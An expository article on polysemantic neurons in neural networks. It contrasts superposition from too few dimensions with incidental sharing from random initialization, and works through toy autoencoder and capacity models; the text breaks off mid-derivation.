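# Necessary and incidental polysemanticity in neural networks

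## Polysemantic neurons and the proposed causes

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for a given input. To learn what a trained network has learned, researchers often start with single neurons. They collect the inputs that make a neuron's activation large and look for what those inputs have in common. Sometimes the inputs clearly share one thing, but often they fall into two or more groups with no visible connection. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one thing is called monosemantic.

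Polysemantic neurons make mechanistic interpretability harder, because the field tries to explain how a network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts. If every neuron represented one thing, a researcher could in principle label the neurons, trace the connections between them and read off the computation. The best known of several proposed explanations for polysemanticity is that networks have more things to represent than neurons. Another is that some neurons start out representing several things by accident, because of the network's random initial weights, and that training then makes this permanent.

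### Features as directions

A layer with m neurons produces m activations for each input. These are the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional space, called the activation space, where each neuron is one axis. With two neurons, the space is a plane, and an input that activates the first neuron at 3 and the second at 1 corresponds to the point (3, 1).

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that a text is in French or that it mentions a dog. Most of the theory treats a feature as a direction in activation space with a strength. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of that theory, write a layer's activations h as a weighted sum:

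h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here n is the number of features, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its strength on a given input. An absent feature has strength zero, and theorists usually assume that most features are absent from most inputs. The sum is a simplification. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, point to features for the days of the week that lie on a circle rather than along a single line, though they think the evidence largely favors treating features as directions.

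A feature's direction may run along one neuron's axis, in which case that neuron alone carries the feature, or at a slant across many axes. Whether to expect features to line up with neurons depends on whether the layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the network or its training treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. The usual cause is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. A ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the plane is first rotated by 45 degrees so that the point lands on the first axis, the ReLU leaves the point where it is, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The effect of the ReLU depends on where the axes lie, so it makes sense to ask what one neuron represents.

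An l1 penalty, a training penalty proportional to the sum of absolute values, also singles out the axes. That sum is 1 at the point (1, 0) and about 1.41 at a point equally far from the origin on the diagonal. Some layers have nothing that singles out the axes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast two parts of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Its hidden layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Its residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has no such operation, so a feature there has no particular reason to lie on an axis.

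### What a polysemantic neuron looks like

The early reports came from image networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation back to Nguyen and colleagues, who in 2016 described neurons that fire for many different types of feature, and credits Olah and colleagues with popularizing it a year later. One neuron that Olah and colleagues showed responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. They took it as a sign that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network. Neuroscientists call a closely related phenomenon in the brain "mixed selectivity."

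Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation in it and interfering with the neuron on those inputs changes the network's behavior with respect to both. They include the second condition because a neuron might become active on two kinds of input but have no influence on what the network does with one of them.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises the possibility that the inputs that activate a seemingly polysemantic neuron in a language model share a word form. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money looks polysemantic when the inputs are sorted by meaning, but it may only be tracking the word. People also decide which inputs count as "unrelated". Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts people have no words for, and a neuron devoted to one of those would seem to respond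 to unrelated inputs. A count of polysemantic neurons can therefore be too high, whatever the cause of polysemanticity.

### Two origins and an ambiguous word

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues distinguished necessary from incidental polysemanticity. Their preliminary post of November 2023, *Incidental polysemanticity*, begins with what they call the classic origin story, in which the data contains more features than the network has neurons, so the network has to put several unrelated features on one neuron to learn the task. This is necessary polysemanticity.

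Lecomte and colleagues propose that neurons can also come to share features when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Before training, a network's weights (the adjustable numbers that connect its neurons) are random, so by chance one neuron will correlate slightly better with dogs than any other neuron does. Training amplifies this correlation, and if something also pushes the network to use few neurons per feature, that neuron tends to become the network's dog neuron. If the same neuron also happened to correlate best with airplanes, it may end up representing both, which they call incidental polysemanticity. The abstract of their 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, lists regularization (terms added to the training loss, such as the l1 penalty) and neural noise as two possible causes.

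The post uses "necessary" in two different senses. In the summary, a shortage of neurons "forces" the network to share them. The explanation of "incidental" contrasts it with sharing that is "necessary in order to achieve low loss", where the loss is the error that training tries to reduce.

If a layer with m neurons represents n features and n is larger than m, some neurons must be polysemantic. Each feature has to move at least one neuron, so at least two features must move the same one, whatever directions the layer uses. But a layer need not represent every feature in its data. A layer with 1,000 neurons, trained on data with a million features, could give one neuron each to the 1,000 most useful and leave the rest unrepresented, and every neuron would be monosemantic. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) finds that many features in its model get either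 a full dimension to themselves or none at all, depending on how much each matters to the loss.

If the layer could have dropped some features instead, sharing neurons was necessary only to achieve a lower loss. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout of one feature picks up traces of the others. When features are rare, two of them are seldom active at once, so interference can add less to the loss than the extra features remove. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), every neuron is monosemantic when features are active on about half of the inputs or more, and sharing becomes more common as features get rarer.

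In the capacity account, a network in superposition must have shared neurons, because it represents more features than it has neurons. Whether a network enters superposition depends on a trade-off, which different data or a different training penalty might reverse. The claim that a language model's neurons are shared out of necessity therefore assumes, without proof, that the trade-off favors superposition in that model.

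### Rotated features

Neurons can also be polysemantic with no shortage of room and no unlucky start. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, A and B, whose directions sit at 45 degrees to the axes:

- A points along (1, 1)/√2.
- B points along (1, −1)/√2.

Suppose two neurons represent two features, A and B, with strengths a and b. If the first neuron's activation is (a + b)/√2 and the second's is (a − b)/√2, both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The features' directions are still orthogonal, so projecting the activations onto A's direction returns exactly a, regardless of b, and the features do not interfere. Rotating the coordinate axes by 45 degrees would align each feature with its own axis. Features that are orthogonal to each other but not aligned with individual neurons are called rotated features.

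Superposition is different because the features interfere with one another in any basis. Suppose three features lie in the same plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and only the second is active, at strength 1. A readout along the first feature's direction then gives −0.5 instead of 0. No rotation can fix this, because a plane has at most two directions at right angles to each other.

A privileged basis discourages rotating features away from the neuron axes but doesn't rule it out. If the two-neuron layer applies a ReLU while B alone is active at strength 1, the activations (0.71, −0.71) become (0.71, 0). The same two readouts then return 0.5 for both A and B, although A was inactive. This error creates pressure during training to move features onto the axes. Bereska and Gavves still hold that a network could represent features as combinations of neurons even in a layer with a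 privileged basis, and nothing obvious rules this out. The pressure may be weak, or training may stop at a solution that is good enough.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The two terms are often used as synonyms, which hides such cases. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by defining superposition in terms of feature directions, not neurons. They set two conditions for a group of features. The directions must overlap, and one decoder, of a type fixed in advance, must be able to read every feature's strength off the activations with only a small error.

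Barez and colleagues apply the same caution to language models. They write that neither the presence of polysemantic neurons nor the success of dictionary learning is enough to show that superposition is the cause. Dictionary learning is a family of methods that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, and these methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

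Whether incidental sharing counts as superposition depends on the definition. In the toy model that Lecomte and colleagues study, two features that share a neuron have opposite signs, so one raises its activation and the other lowers it. Their directions lie on the same line, while at least one other neuron goes unused. This is superposition if the term requires only overlapping directions, but not if it requires more features than dimensions. The second definition is better for deciding whether the network had too few dimensions to give each feature its own.

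### Why the cause matters

If features share neurons because a layer has too few neurons, the only ways to end the sharing are to add neurons, which makes the network larger, or to drop features. An engineer who trains such a network to have monosemantic neurons at a fixed width should therefore expect it to perform worse.

Adding neurons is a poor remedy for accidental sharing, because chance collisions continue until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, by the estimate in *Incidental polysemanticity*. With 1,000 features, 1,000 neurons are enough to give each feature its own, but collisions continue until there are around a million. Different training might undo accidental sharing in the same architecture, perhaps without hurting performance. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating the shared neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, so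 that later layers receive the same signal as before, then adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and training for a few more steps. They hope the copies will drift apart and each keep one of the two features, but they report no test of this.

Rotated features should be the easiest to deal with, because they require only a change of coordinates and no retraining, provided that someone can find the right coordinates.

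### Who holds which view

The capacity account is dominant. Olah and colleagues gave an early version in 2020, when they described an image network in which a car-detecting neuron feeds into neurons that otherwise seem to detect dogs. Elhage and colleagues then formalized the idea mathematically in their toy models, and much of the later work on extracting features from language models takes it as a premise.

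Bereska and Gavves's review lists three hypotheses about where polysemantic neurons come from: rotated features, redundancy due to noise, and superposition. The redundancy hypothesis starts from training methods such as dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. A feature that depends on one neuron disappears whenever that neuron is off, so it is safer to spread each feature over several. If 100 features each occupy three neurons in a layer of 200, that makes 300 assignments for 200 neurons, so some neurons must take more than one feature even though there are twice as many neurons as features. Redundancy is therefore hard to classify as either incidental or necessary, because noise causes the spreading, but the spreading can then make overlap unavoidable.

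Bereska and Gavves list three proposed causes and adopt superposition as their working hypothesis. In their formal statement, a network fits in more features than it has neurons because each feature uses a combination of neurons, and these combinations overlap. Their list does not include the possibility that features come to share a neuron through chance collision.

Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis that is not yet established, and they cite the result of Lecomte and colleagues as evidence for another, possibly complementary mechanism. Lecomte and colleagues describe the necessary and incidental origins of polysemanticity as compatible. They leave open which origin accounts for most of the polysemanticity in real networks, and whether anyone could tell from the trained network alone.

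## How a network divides too few dimensions among too many features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied the trade-off between representing more features and the interference this causes, using a network small enough that a reader can work out much of it by hand. Most later theory starts from their set-up.

### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to return its own input after passing it through a narrower layer. Here the input x is a list of n numbers, the strengths of n features, and the narrow layer has m dimensions, with n greater than m. A matrix W maps the input to the hidden vector h, and the same matrix, transposed, maps it back:

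h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. Entry i of WᵀWx is the readout along that direction. It equals the feature's strength times |Wᵢ|², plus interference from every other active feature whose direction is not orthogonal to Wᵢ. The bias b adds a learned constant to each readout before the ReLU.

Nobody has a list of a real network's features, so Elhage and colleagues generated synthetic data. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and an active feature has a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors on all features, each weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenter sets. Importance represents how much a feature helps a real network with its task, since some help more than others.

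Without the ReLU the network is linear, and it never gains from representing more than m features. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a formula adapted from earlier work on linear networks, in which the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from features that the network represents weakly or not at all, and the second is the loss from interference. With two features of importance 1 and a single dimension, representing one feature and dropping the other gives a total loss of 1. Adding the other feature in the opposite direction, at full length, lowers the first sum to 0 but raises the second to 2, because each feature disturbs the readout of the other. Shortening both directions can reduce the total to 1, the same as dropping a feature, but no choice of lengths does better.

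### Two features on one axis

The ReLU changes this result. If the same two features share the single dimension with W = [1, −1] and b = 0, they point in opposite directions. The hidden layer is then the number x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If only the first feature is active, at strength 0.8, the two readouts are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns −0.8 into 0, so both outputs are correct. Errors appear only when both features are active. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, the hidden number is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each output is 0.3 too low. In general, each output is too low by the strength of the weaker feature.

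If two strengths are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the square of the weaker one averages 1/6. Both features have this error when they are active together, which happens on a fraction p² of inputs, so with importances of 1 the average loss from sharing is p²/3. If the network instead gives the dimension to one feature and drops the other, the best output for the dropped feature is its average strength, p/2, on every input, and the average loss is p/3 − p²/4.

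| Probability p that a feature is active | Cost of sharing | Cost of dropping one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.000033 | 0.0033 |

Sharing a dimension gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. For features active on one input in a hundred, the loss from sharing is about a hundredth of the loss from dropping a feature. Shi and colleagues describe the same contrast between decoders. As the features get rarer, the fraction of each feature's variance that a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained approaches zero, while any linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained.

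Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, extend the comparison to any n and m. They start from a layout in which m features each have their own dimension and the rest are dropped. They then place one dropped feature opposite one of the m represented features. For rare, independent features, the benefit of this change is proportional to p and the harm to p². A layout with no sharing is therefore never the best when n is greater than m and features of equal importance are rare enough.

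The loss from sharing an axis depends on how often the two features are active at the same time, so it matters whether they are independent. Two features that never occur together can share an axis without loss. If they always occurred together, the loss from sharing would be p/3, slightly more than from dropping one of them.

A third feature on the same axis would cause more interference, because it would have to point the same way as one of the other two. Its readout would then be positive whenever that feature was active, and the ReLU removes only negative values. More dimensions allow other arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions and five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. With p at 0.2, it represented four features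 as two opposite pairs, and with p at 0.1, it represented all five as a pentagon.

In a pentagon, each feature's two nearest neighbors lie 72 degrees away and cause a small positive interference, about 0.31 for directions of length 1. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbors' readouts down to 0, but it also lowers the feature's own readout from 1 to 0.69. Lengthening all the directions and making the bias more negative to match restores the readout to 1 at full strength, but weaker activations still come out too low. For example, an activation of strength 0.5 gives an output of about 0.28.

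### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

These small cases suggest that a feature can get a whole dimension, part of one, or none. Elhage and colleagues mapped when each outcome occurs, again using two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the results of the rest. They also compared the exact losses of three layouts: [1, 0], which drops the second feature; [0, 1], which drops the first; and [1, −1], which makes the two share the dimension.

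The calculation from the last section extends to unequal importances. If the second feature has importance I, the loss is p²(1 + I)/6 when the features share a dimension, I(p/3 − p²/4) when the network drops the second feature, and p/3 − p²/4 when it drops the first. At p = 0.5, sharing has the lowest loss only when the two importances are within a factor of 1.5 of each other. The factor is 17.5 at p = 0.1 and nearly 200 at p = 0.01. When p is below about 0.16, sharing has the lowest loss over the whole range of importances in the experiment.

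Features are therefore more likely to share a dimension when they are rare and similar in importance. If one feature is much more important than the other, disturbing its readout increases the loss a lot, while representing the other feature reduces it only a little. The trained networks showed the same regions as the calculation, with sharp boundaries. As importance or p crosses a boundary, the best layout switches abruptly from one of the three to another, and the second feature jumps from no representation to a full-length direction. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with physics.

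Larger networks behave similarly. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and each feature 30 percent less important than the one before, a network represented only the five most important features when all features were always active. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions. The most important ones kept their own dimensions longest, but at high sparsity every feature shared. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

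### Capacity

Having one's own dimension and sharing with a single partner are only two points on a scale. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues measure where a feature lies on that scale by its capacity, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Cᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including feature i, whose term is |Wᵢ|⁴. If every other direction is orthogonal to Wᵢ, the other terms vanish and the capacity is 1. Overlap adds to the denominator and lowers the capacity. A feature the network drops has Wᵢ = 0, which makes the formula 0/0, so Scherlis and colleagues set its capacity to 0.

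Two opposite features on one axis each have capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Three features in a plane at 120 degrees to each other have capacity 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 each, and five features in a regular pentagon have 0.4 each. In each case the capacities sum to the number of dimensions, which is 1 for the pair and 2 for the triangle and the pentagon. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ also equals the squared correlation between a feature's strength and its linear readout. A capacity of 0.5 then means that the readout, before any ReLU, explains half of the feature's variance.

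The total capacity can't exceed m. Row i of the n-by-n matrix WᵀW lists the overlaps of feature i with every feature, and Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between that row and the i-th coordinate axis of n-dimensional space. All n rows lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, because W has only m rows. The squared cosine between an axis and any vector in that subspace is at most the squared length of the projection of the axis's unit vector onto the subspace. These squared lengths sum over all n axes to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

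Some layouts waste capacity. Suppose two features in a plane lie on the two axes and a third lies halfway between them, all with length 1. Their capacities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, for a total of about 1.83 out of a possible 2. These features all lie within one quarter of the plane, while the triangle spreads three features evenly and uses all the capacity.

### Equal marginal benefits

Scherlis and colleagues then write the loss as a function of how capacity is divided among the features, with capacities C₁ to Cₙ each between 0 and 1 and totaling at most m. They assume that more capacity for a feature never raises the loss, so the best network uses all the available capacity. This approach requires every such division to correspond to some matrix W, and they prove that it does.

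The marginal benefit of a feature is the rate at which the loss falls as that feature gets more capacity. If two features each hold part of a dimension and one has a higher marginal benefit, moving a little capacity to it from the other lowers the loss. At the optimum, therefore, all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 must have the same marginal benefit. A feature with a whole dimension may have a higher marginal benefit because its capacity can't increase, and a dropped feature, with no capacity, may have a lower one because its capacity can't decrease.

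Whether any feature gets a capacity between 0 and 1 depends on how the marginal benefit changes with capacity. With diminishing returns, each further bit of capacity helps a feature less than the one before. Moving capacity from one feature to another then raises the marginal benefit of the first and lowers that of the second until the two are equal, often while both capacities are between 0 and 1.

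With increasing returns, the same process amplifies small differences. Two equal features that start with half a dimension each are in an unstable balance. If one gains a little, its marginal benefit rises and the other's falls, so the next transfer in the same direction brings an even larger benefit. The transfers continue until one feature has a full dimension and the other has none. Features therefore never share a dimension, and the network leaves out those that don't fit.

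### The quadratic model and the role of kurtosis

To find out which kind of returns occurs when, Scherlis and colleagues needed a model that they could solve exactly. Theirs has to compute a number from the features instead of returning them. The target is y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₙxₙ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the output is the total over neurons plus a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error works out to

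(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where κ is the kurtosis, here simply the average of xᵢ⁴. The first sum measures how far the network is from giving each feature its proper weight in the output. The second measures interference, which in this model means that the output depends on products such as x₁x₂ that play no part in the target. Two opposite directions interfere as much as two identical ones, because squaring removes the sign. The device that made sharing cheap in the autoencoder is therefore missing, and only a large κ, which gives the first sum more weight, can make interference worth accepting.

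Kurtosis is closely tied to sparsity. If a feature is active with probability p, and its active values are uniformly distributed over a range centered on zero, then κ = 1.8/p. A feature that is always active has a κ of 1.8, one that is active on 60 percent of inputs has 3, and one that is active on 20 percent has 9. Kurtosis also depends on how the active values are distributed, so a feature with Gaussian values has a κ of 3 even if it is always active.

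When the lengths of the directions are chosen to minimize the loss for given capacities, the marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is

2 [ (κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2) ]²

The capacity Cᵢ appears only in the denominator, multiplied by κ − 3. If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so the marginal benefit of capacity diminishes. At κ = 9 and an importance of 1, it falls from 32 when the feature has no capacity to 2 when it has a full dimension. If κ is below 3, the marginal benefit increases with capacity. At κ = 1.8 and the same importance, it rises from 0.32 to 2. At κ = 3, it is constant.

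So when the kurtosis κ is 3 or less, the network gives a whole dimension to each of the m most important features and drops all the others, however many there are. The only exception is when κ is exactly 3 and several features are equally important. Any division of capacity among those features then gives the same loss, including one in which they share dimensions.

Six features of importance 1 in three dimensions show the change. Either all six get half a dimension each, or three get a whole dimension and the network drops three. The loss formula gives:

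| Kurtosis | Active on this fraction of inputs | Loss if all six share | Loss if the network drops three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

All three rows have twice as many features as dimensions, but sharing has the lower loss only in the first, so a shortage of dimensions is not enough to produce sharing.

### Six features in three dimensions

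Unequal importances show how the rule divides capacity. Take n = 6, m = 3 and κ = 9, with five features of importance 1 and one odd feature of importance V. Setting the marginal benefits equal means that the expression inside the square brackets, 8vᵢ/(6Cᵢ + 2), must have the same value λ for every feature that shares. Solving for the capacity gives

Cᵢ = (8vᵢ/λ − 2)/6

and λ follows from the condition that the six capacities add up to 3. While all six features share, that condition reads 8(5 + V)/λ − 12 = 18, so λ = 8(5 + V)/30, and the odd feature's capacity is 5V/(5 + V) − 1/3.

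| Importance V of the odd feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 5/14 ≈ 0.36 or less | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 20/11 ≈ 1.82 or more | 1 | 0.40 |

Every row adds up to 3. At V = 1.5, for example, 0.8205 + 5 × 0.4359 = 3.000. The marginal benefits λ are also equal, at 12/(6 × 0.8205 + 2) = 1.733 for the odd feature and 8/(6 × 0.4359 + 2) = 1.733 for the others.

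When one of six features sharing three dimensions is 50 percent more important than the others, its share rises from half a dimension to more than four fifths of one. When it is 82 percent more important, it gets a whole dimension, and the other five share the remaining two. If its importance falls below about 0.36, it gets nothing, and the other five share all three dimensions.

In this model, making features rarer does much more to keep unimportant features represented than to make important ones share dimensions. With κ = 180, which corresponds to features active on 1 percent of inputs, the network drops the odd feature only when its importance is below about 0.018. The importance above which that feature gets a whole dimension rises only to about 2.46, and it never exceeds 2.5 however large κ becomes.

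The exact boundaries apply only to the quadratic model. For two features in one dimension that are each active on 20 percent of inputs, the more important one gets the dimension to itself in that model when it is at least 4 times as important as the other. In the toy autoencoder, by the losses given earlier, it must be at least 7.5 times as important.

Scherlis and colleagues also trained both kinds of network with squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed version of the ReLU) as the nonlinearity. In their own model, all three produced the same broad pattern, in which common features switched abruptly between a whole dimension and none, while rare features changed gradually and shared dimensions along the way. In the autoencoder with six features in three dimensions, by contrast, capacities stayed near one half over a wide range of settings, presumably because features had paired up in opposite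 directions. Some features also shared dimensions even when they were orders of magnitude more important than any other. The general rule about marginal benefits probably carries over to other networks better than any particular number does.

### Spare dimensions and rotated features

If m is at least n, every feature can have a capacity of 1 without exceeding the budget. This is optimal because more capacity never raises the loss. Orthogonal directions bring the loss to zero in both models, with |Wᵢ|² = vᵢ in the quadratic model and with length 1 and no bias in the autoencoder. The theory therefore predicts no sharing in a layer with enough dimensions, however rare the features are.

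If two features in such a layer interfere, capacity theory does not explain why. Either training stopped short of the optimum, or the loss included something the theory leaves out, such as an l1 penalty or noise.

Capacity also doesn't measure whether features line up with neurons. The formula uses only the dot products between feature directions, which don't change when all the directions are rotated together. Features that each have their own neuron therefore keep a capacity of 1 when rotated, so capacities of 1 don't show that each feature has its own neuron.

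The toy autoencoder's hidden layer applies no nonlinearity, so the loss depends on the weight matrix W only through WᵀW, and rotating the hidden space leaves the loss unchanged. Any network in this model that represents more features than it has hidden dimensions is in superposition, but which of its hidden neurons look polysemantic depends partly on an arbitrary rotation.

How the features group together still affects how much a rotation could reduce polysemanticity. If the features form many small groups in separate subspaces, such as opposite pairs, some rotation gives neurons that each respond to only a few features. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, so neurons mix many features under any rotation.

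### The geometry of overlap in 2026

Scherlis and colleagues proved in 2022 that when a layout uses all its capacity, its features fall into groups that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, so features in different groups don't interfere with each other. Each group spreads evenly over its own subspace, an arrangement mathematicians call a tight frame.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give an equivalent description using the matrix WWᵀ, which measures how strongly the features together cover each direction of the hidden layer. Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails lie opposite each other on the remaining axis. The matrix stretches the plane by a factor of 1.5 and the axis by a factor of 2. If each feature's direction has length 1, its capacity is the inverse of the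 factor, which is 2/3 for rock, paper and scissors and 1/2 for heads and tails. The five capacities add up to 3. Relabeling the features does not change WWᵀ, so a researcher can use it to look for groups without knowing in advance which features belong together.

Ivanov and colleagues found that trained networks use nearly all their capacity, though they have confirmed this only in toy models. They trained 3,200 autoencoders with 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, varying the features from always active to active on 1 percent of inputs. In nearly all of these networks, the total capacity came close to m. The match was slightly worse for the rarest features, some of which spread over several groups. Every network had at least twice as many features as dimensions, so the runs provide no evidence about layers with enough dimensions for every feature.

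They also point out that features may share a subspace because they are related, as the days of the week are. The theories of Elhage and Scherlis don't cover this case because they assume that features are independent. Ivanov and colleagues use "incidental interference" for the overlap of unrelated features that rarely occur together, but this overlap would count as necessary in the terms of Lecomte and colleagues because it saves dimensions.

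Guo and colleagues found that a network can drop some features even when all of them are equally important and equally frequent. They trained the toy autoencoder with 10,000 such features, of which 50 were active on an average input. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions close to zero. These networks still represented more features than they had dimensions. Wider networks represented more features, and above a critical width they represented all of them.

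The quadratic model doesn't behave like this. With κ above 3, it divides capacity equally among equal features however many there are, because returns diminish all the way from 0 to 1. The split that Guo and colleagues found suggests that in the autoencoder the first sliver of capacity is worth too little to a feature, at least when many others are active. Their own explanation compares two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same whatever the width, while representing it costs more the more features are active and less the wider the layer is. Equating the two gives a critical width proportional to

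k̄ ln(n/k̄)

where k̄ is the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000 this is about 265, up to a constant factor of order one. Below the critical width the loss hardly depends on the width, and above it the loss falls roughly as 1/m. When some features are more frequent than others, the frequent ones get more of the hidden space, and the rarest are the last that the network represents.

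That formula matches a result about recovering the active features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, take the directions as given and ask when ReLU(WᵀWx + b) identifies exactly the active features, assuming each feature is either on or off. If the directions are spread evenly enough and the active features are chosen at random, it succeeds with high probability when the number of active features is well below m/log n. If it must succeed for every combination of active features, the limit is much lower, on the order of √m.

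In one example, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and every pair has an overlap of 1/7 or −1/7. With three features active, an inactive feature's readout is at most 3/7 and an active one's is at least 5/7, so a threshold between these values always separates them. With four active, both readouts can equal 4/7, so the threshold fails for some combinations. The plotted example has six active features, however, and the threshold still separates them from the rest. A network can therefore tolerate much more overlap if it only needs to be right on typical inputs than if it must be right on all of them. Training loss depends mostly on typical inputs because it is an average over inputs.

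## How features come to share a neuron by chance

The capacity account predicts that features won't share neurons in a layer with at least as many neurons as features. But even in such a layer, a dog neuron can also end up representing airplanes because both features happen to start out most strongly tied to it.

### Counting collisions

Lecomte and colleagues call this a collision. Before training, no neuron differs systematically from any other. Whichever neuron has the strongest link to feature A, the chance that feature B's strongest link goes to the same neuron is therefore 1/m. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

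n(n − 1)/2m ≈ n²/2m

Three features on the same neuron count as three colliding pairs.

Features share neurons by chance as people share birthdays, with features in place of people and neurons in place of days. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, so on average 253/365, or about 0.7, pairs share a birthday, even though there are almost 16 days for every person. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people, while doubling the number of days only halves the expected number of shared birthdays.

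If a layer has exactly as many neurons as features, about 26 percent of the neurons are the strongest match for two or more features, and about 37 percent are the strongest match for none. Doubling the number of neurons halves the expected number of pairs of features that share a neuron. For n features, the expected number of such pairs is about one with n²/2 neurons and one half with n² neurons. With 256 features, a layer needs about 32,768 neurons, or 128 per feature, to reduce the expected number to one.

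The count describes only the starting weights. Whether a collision leads to a shared neuron depends on what training does with it.

### A model with neurons to spare

To follow collisions through training, Lecomte and colleagues modified the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. Their network has n inputs, a hidden layer of m neurons and n outputs, and it computes

x′ = ReLU(WWᵀx)

The direction Wᵢ of feature i is a row of W here instead of a column, but the computation is the same as in the earlier model without the bias. The weight Wᵢₖ connects feature i to neuron k. The starting weights are independent samples from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of order 1/√m, so each direction starts with a length of about 1, whatever the width m.

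The model differs from the earlier one in three ways. It has at least as many neurons as features, so sharing neurons is never necessary. Exactly one feature is active on each training input, always at strength 1. The loss includes an l1 penalty on the hidden activations, weighted by a coefficient λ.

When only feature i is active, the hidden activations are simply the weights in Wᵢ, and output j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ). The loss is therefore

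Σᵢ [ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

where |Wᵢ| is the ordinary length of Wᵢ and ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Apart from the penalty, the loss is zero if every direction has length 1 and no two directions form an angle of less than 90 degrees.

Lecomte and colleagues argue that using the same weights to encode and decode loses little generality. If the encoding and decoding weights were separate, training would make each reinforce the other, and they would end up almost identical as long as they started small or training included some weight decay, a mild pressure toward small weights.

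The l1 penalty matters much more. In the comments on the post, a reader asked why the model needed it, and expected every neuron to be highly polysemantic without it. Lecomte agreed that every neuron would then have a nonzero weight for every feature. But he pointed out that the layer, like the hidden layer of the earlier toy autoencoder, would have no privileged basis, so calling a single neuron polysemantic would mean little.

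Another reader, Katta, wondered whether the model's polysemantic neurons were just rotated features. The reply was that after training every weight is either 0 or close to ±1. Each feature therefore lies on one neuron's axis, so rotation can't explain the sharing.

### Three forces on the weights

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For this loss, the direction of feature i changes over training time t as

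dWᵢ/dt = (1 − |Wᵢ|²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ)

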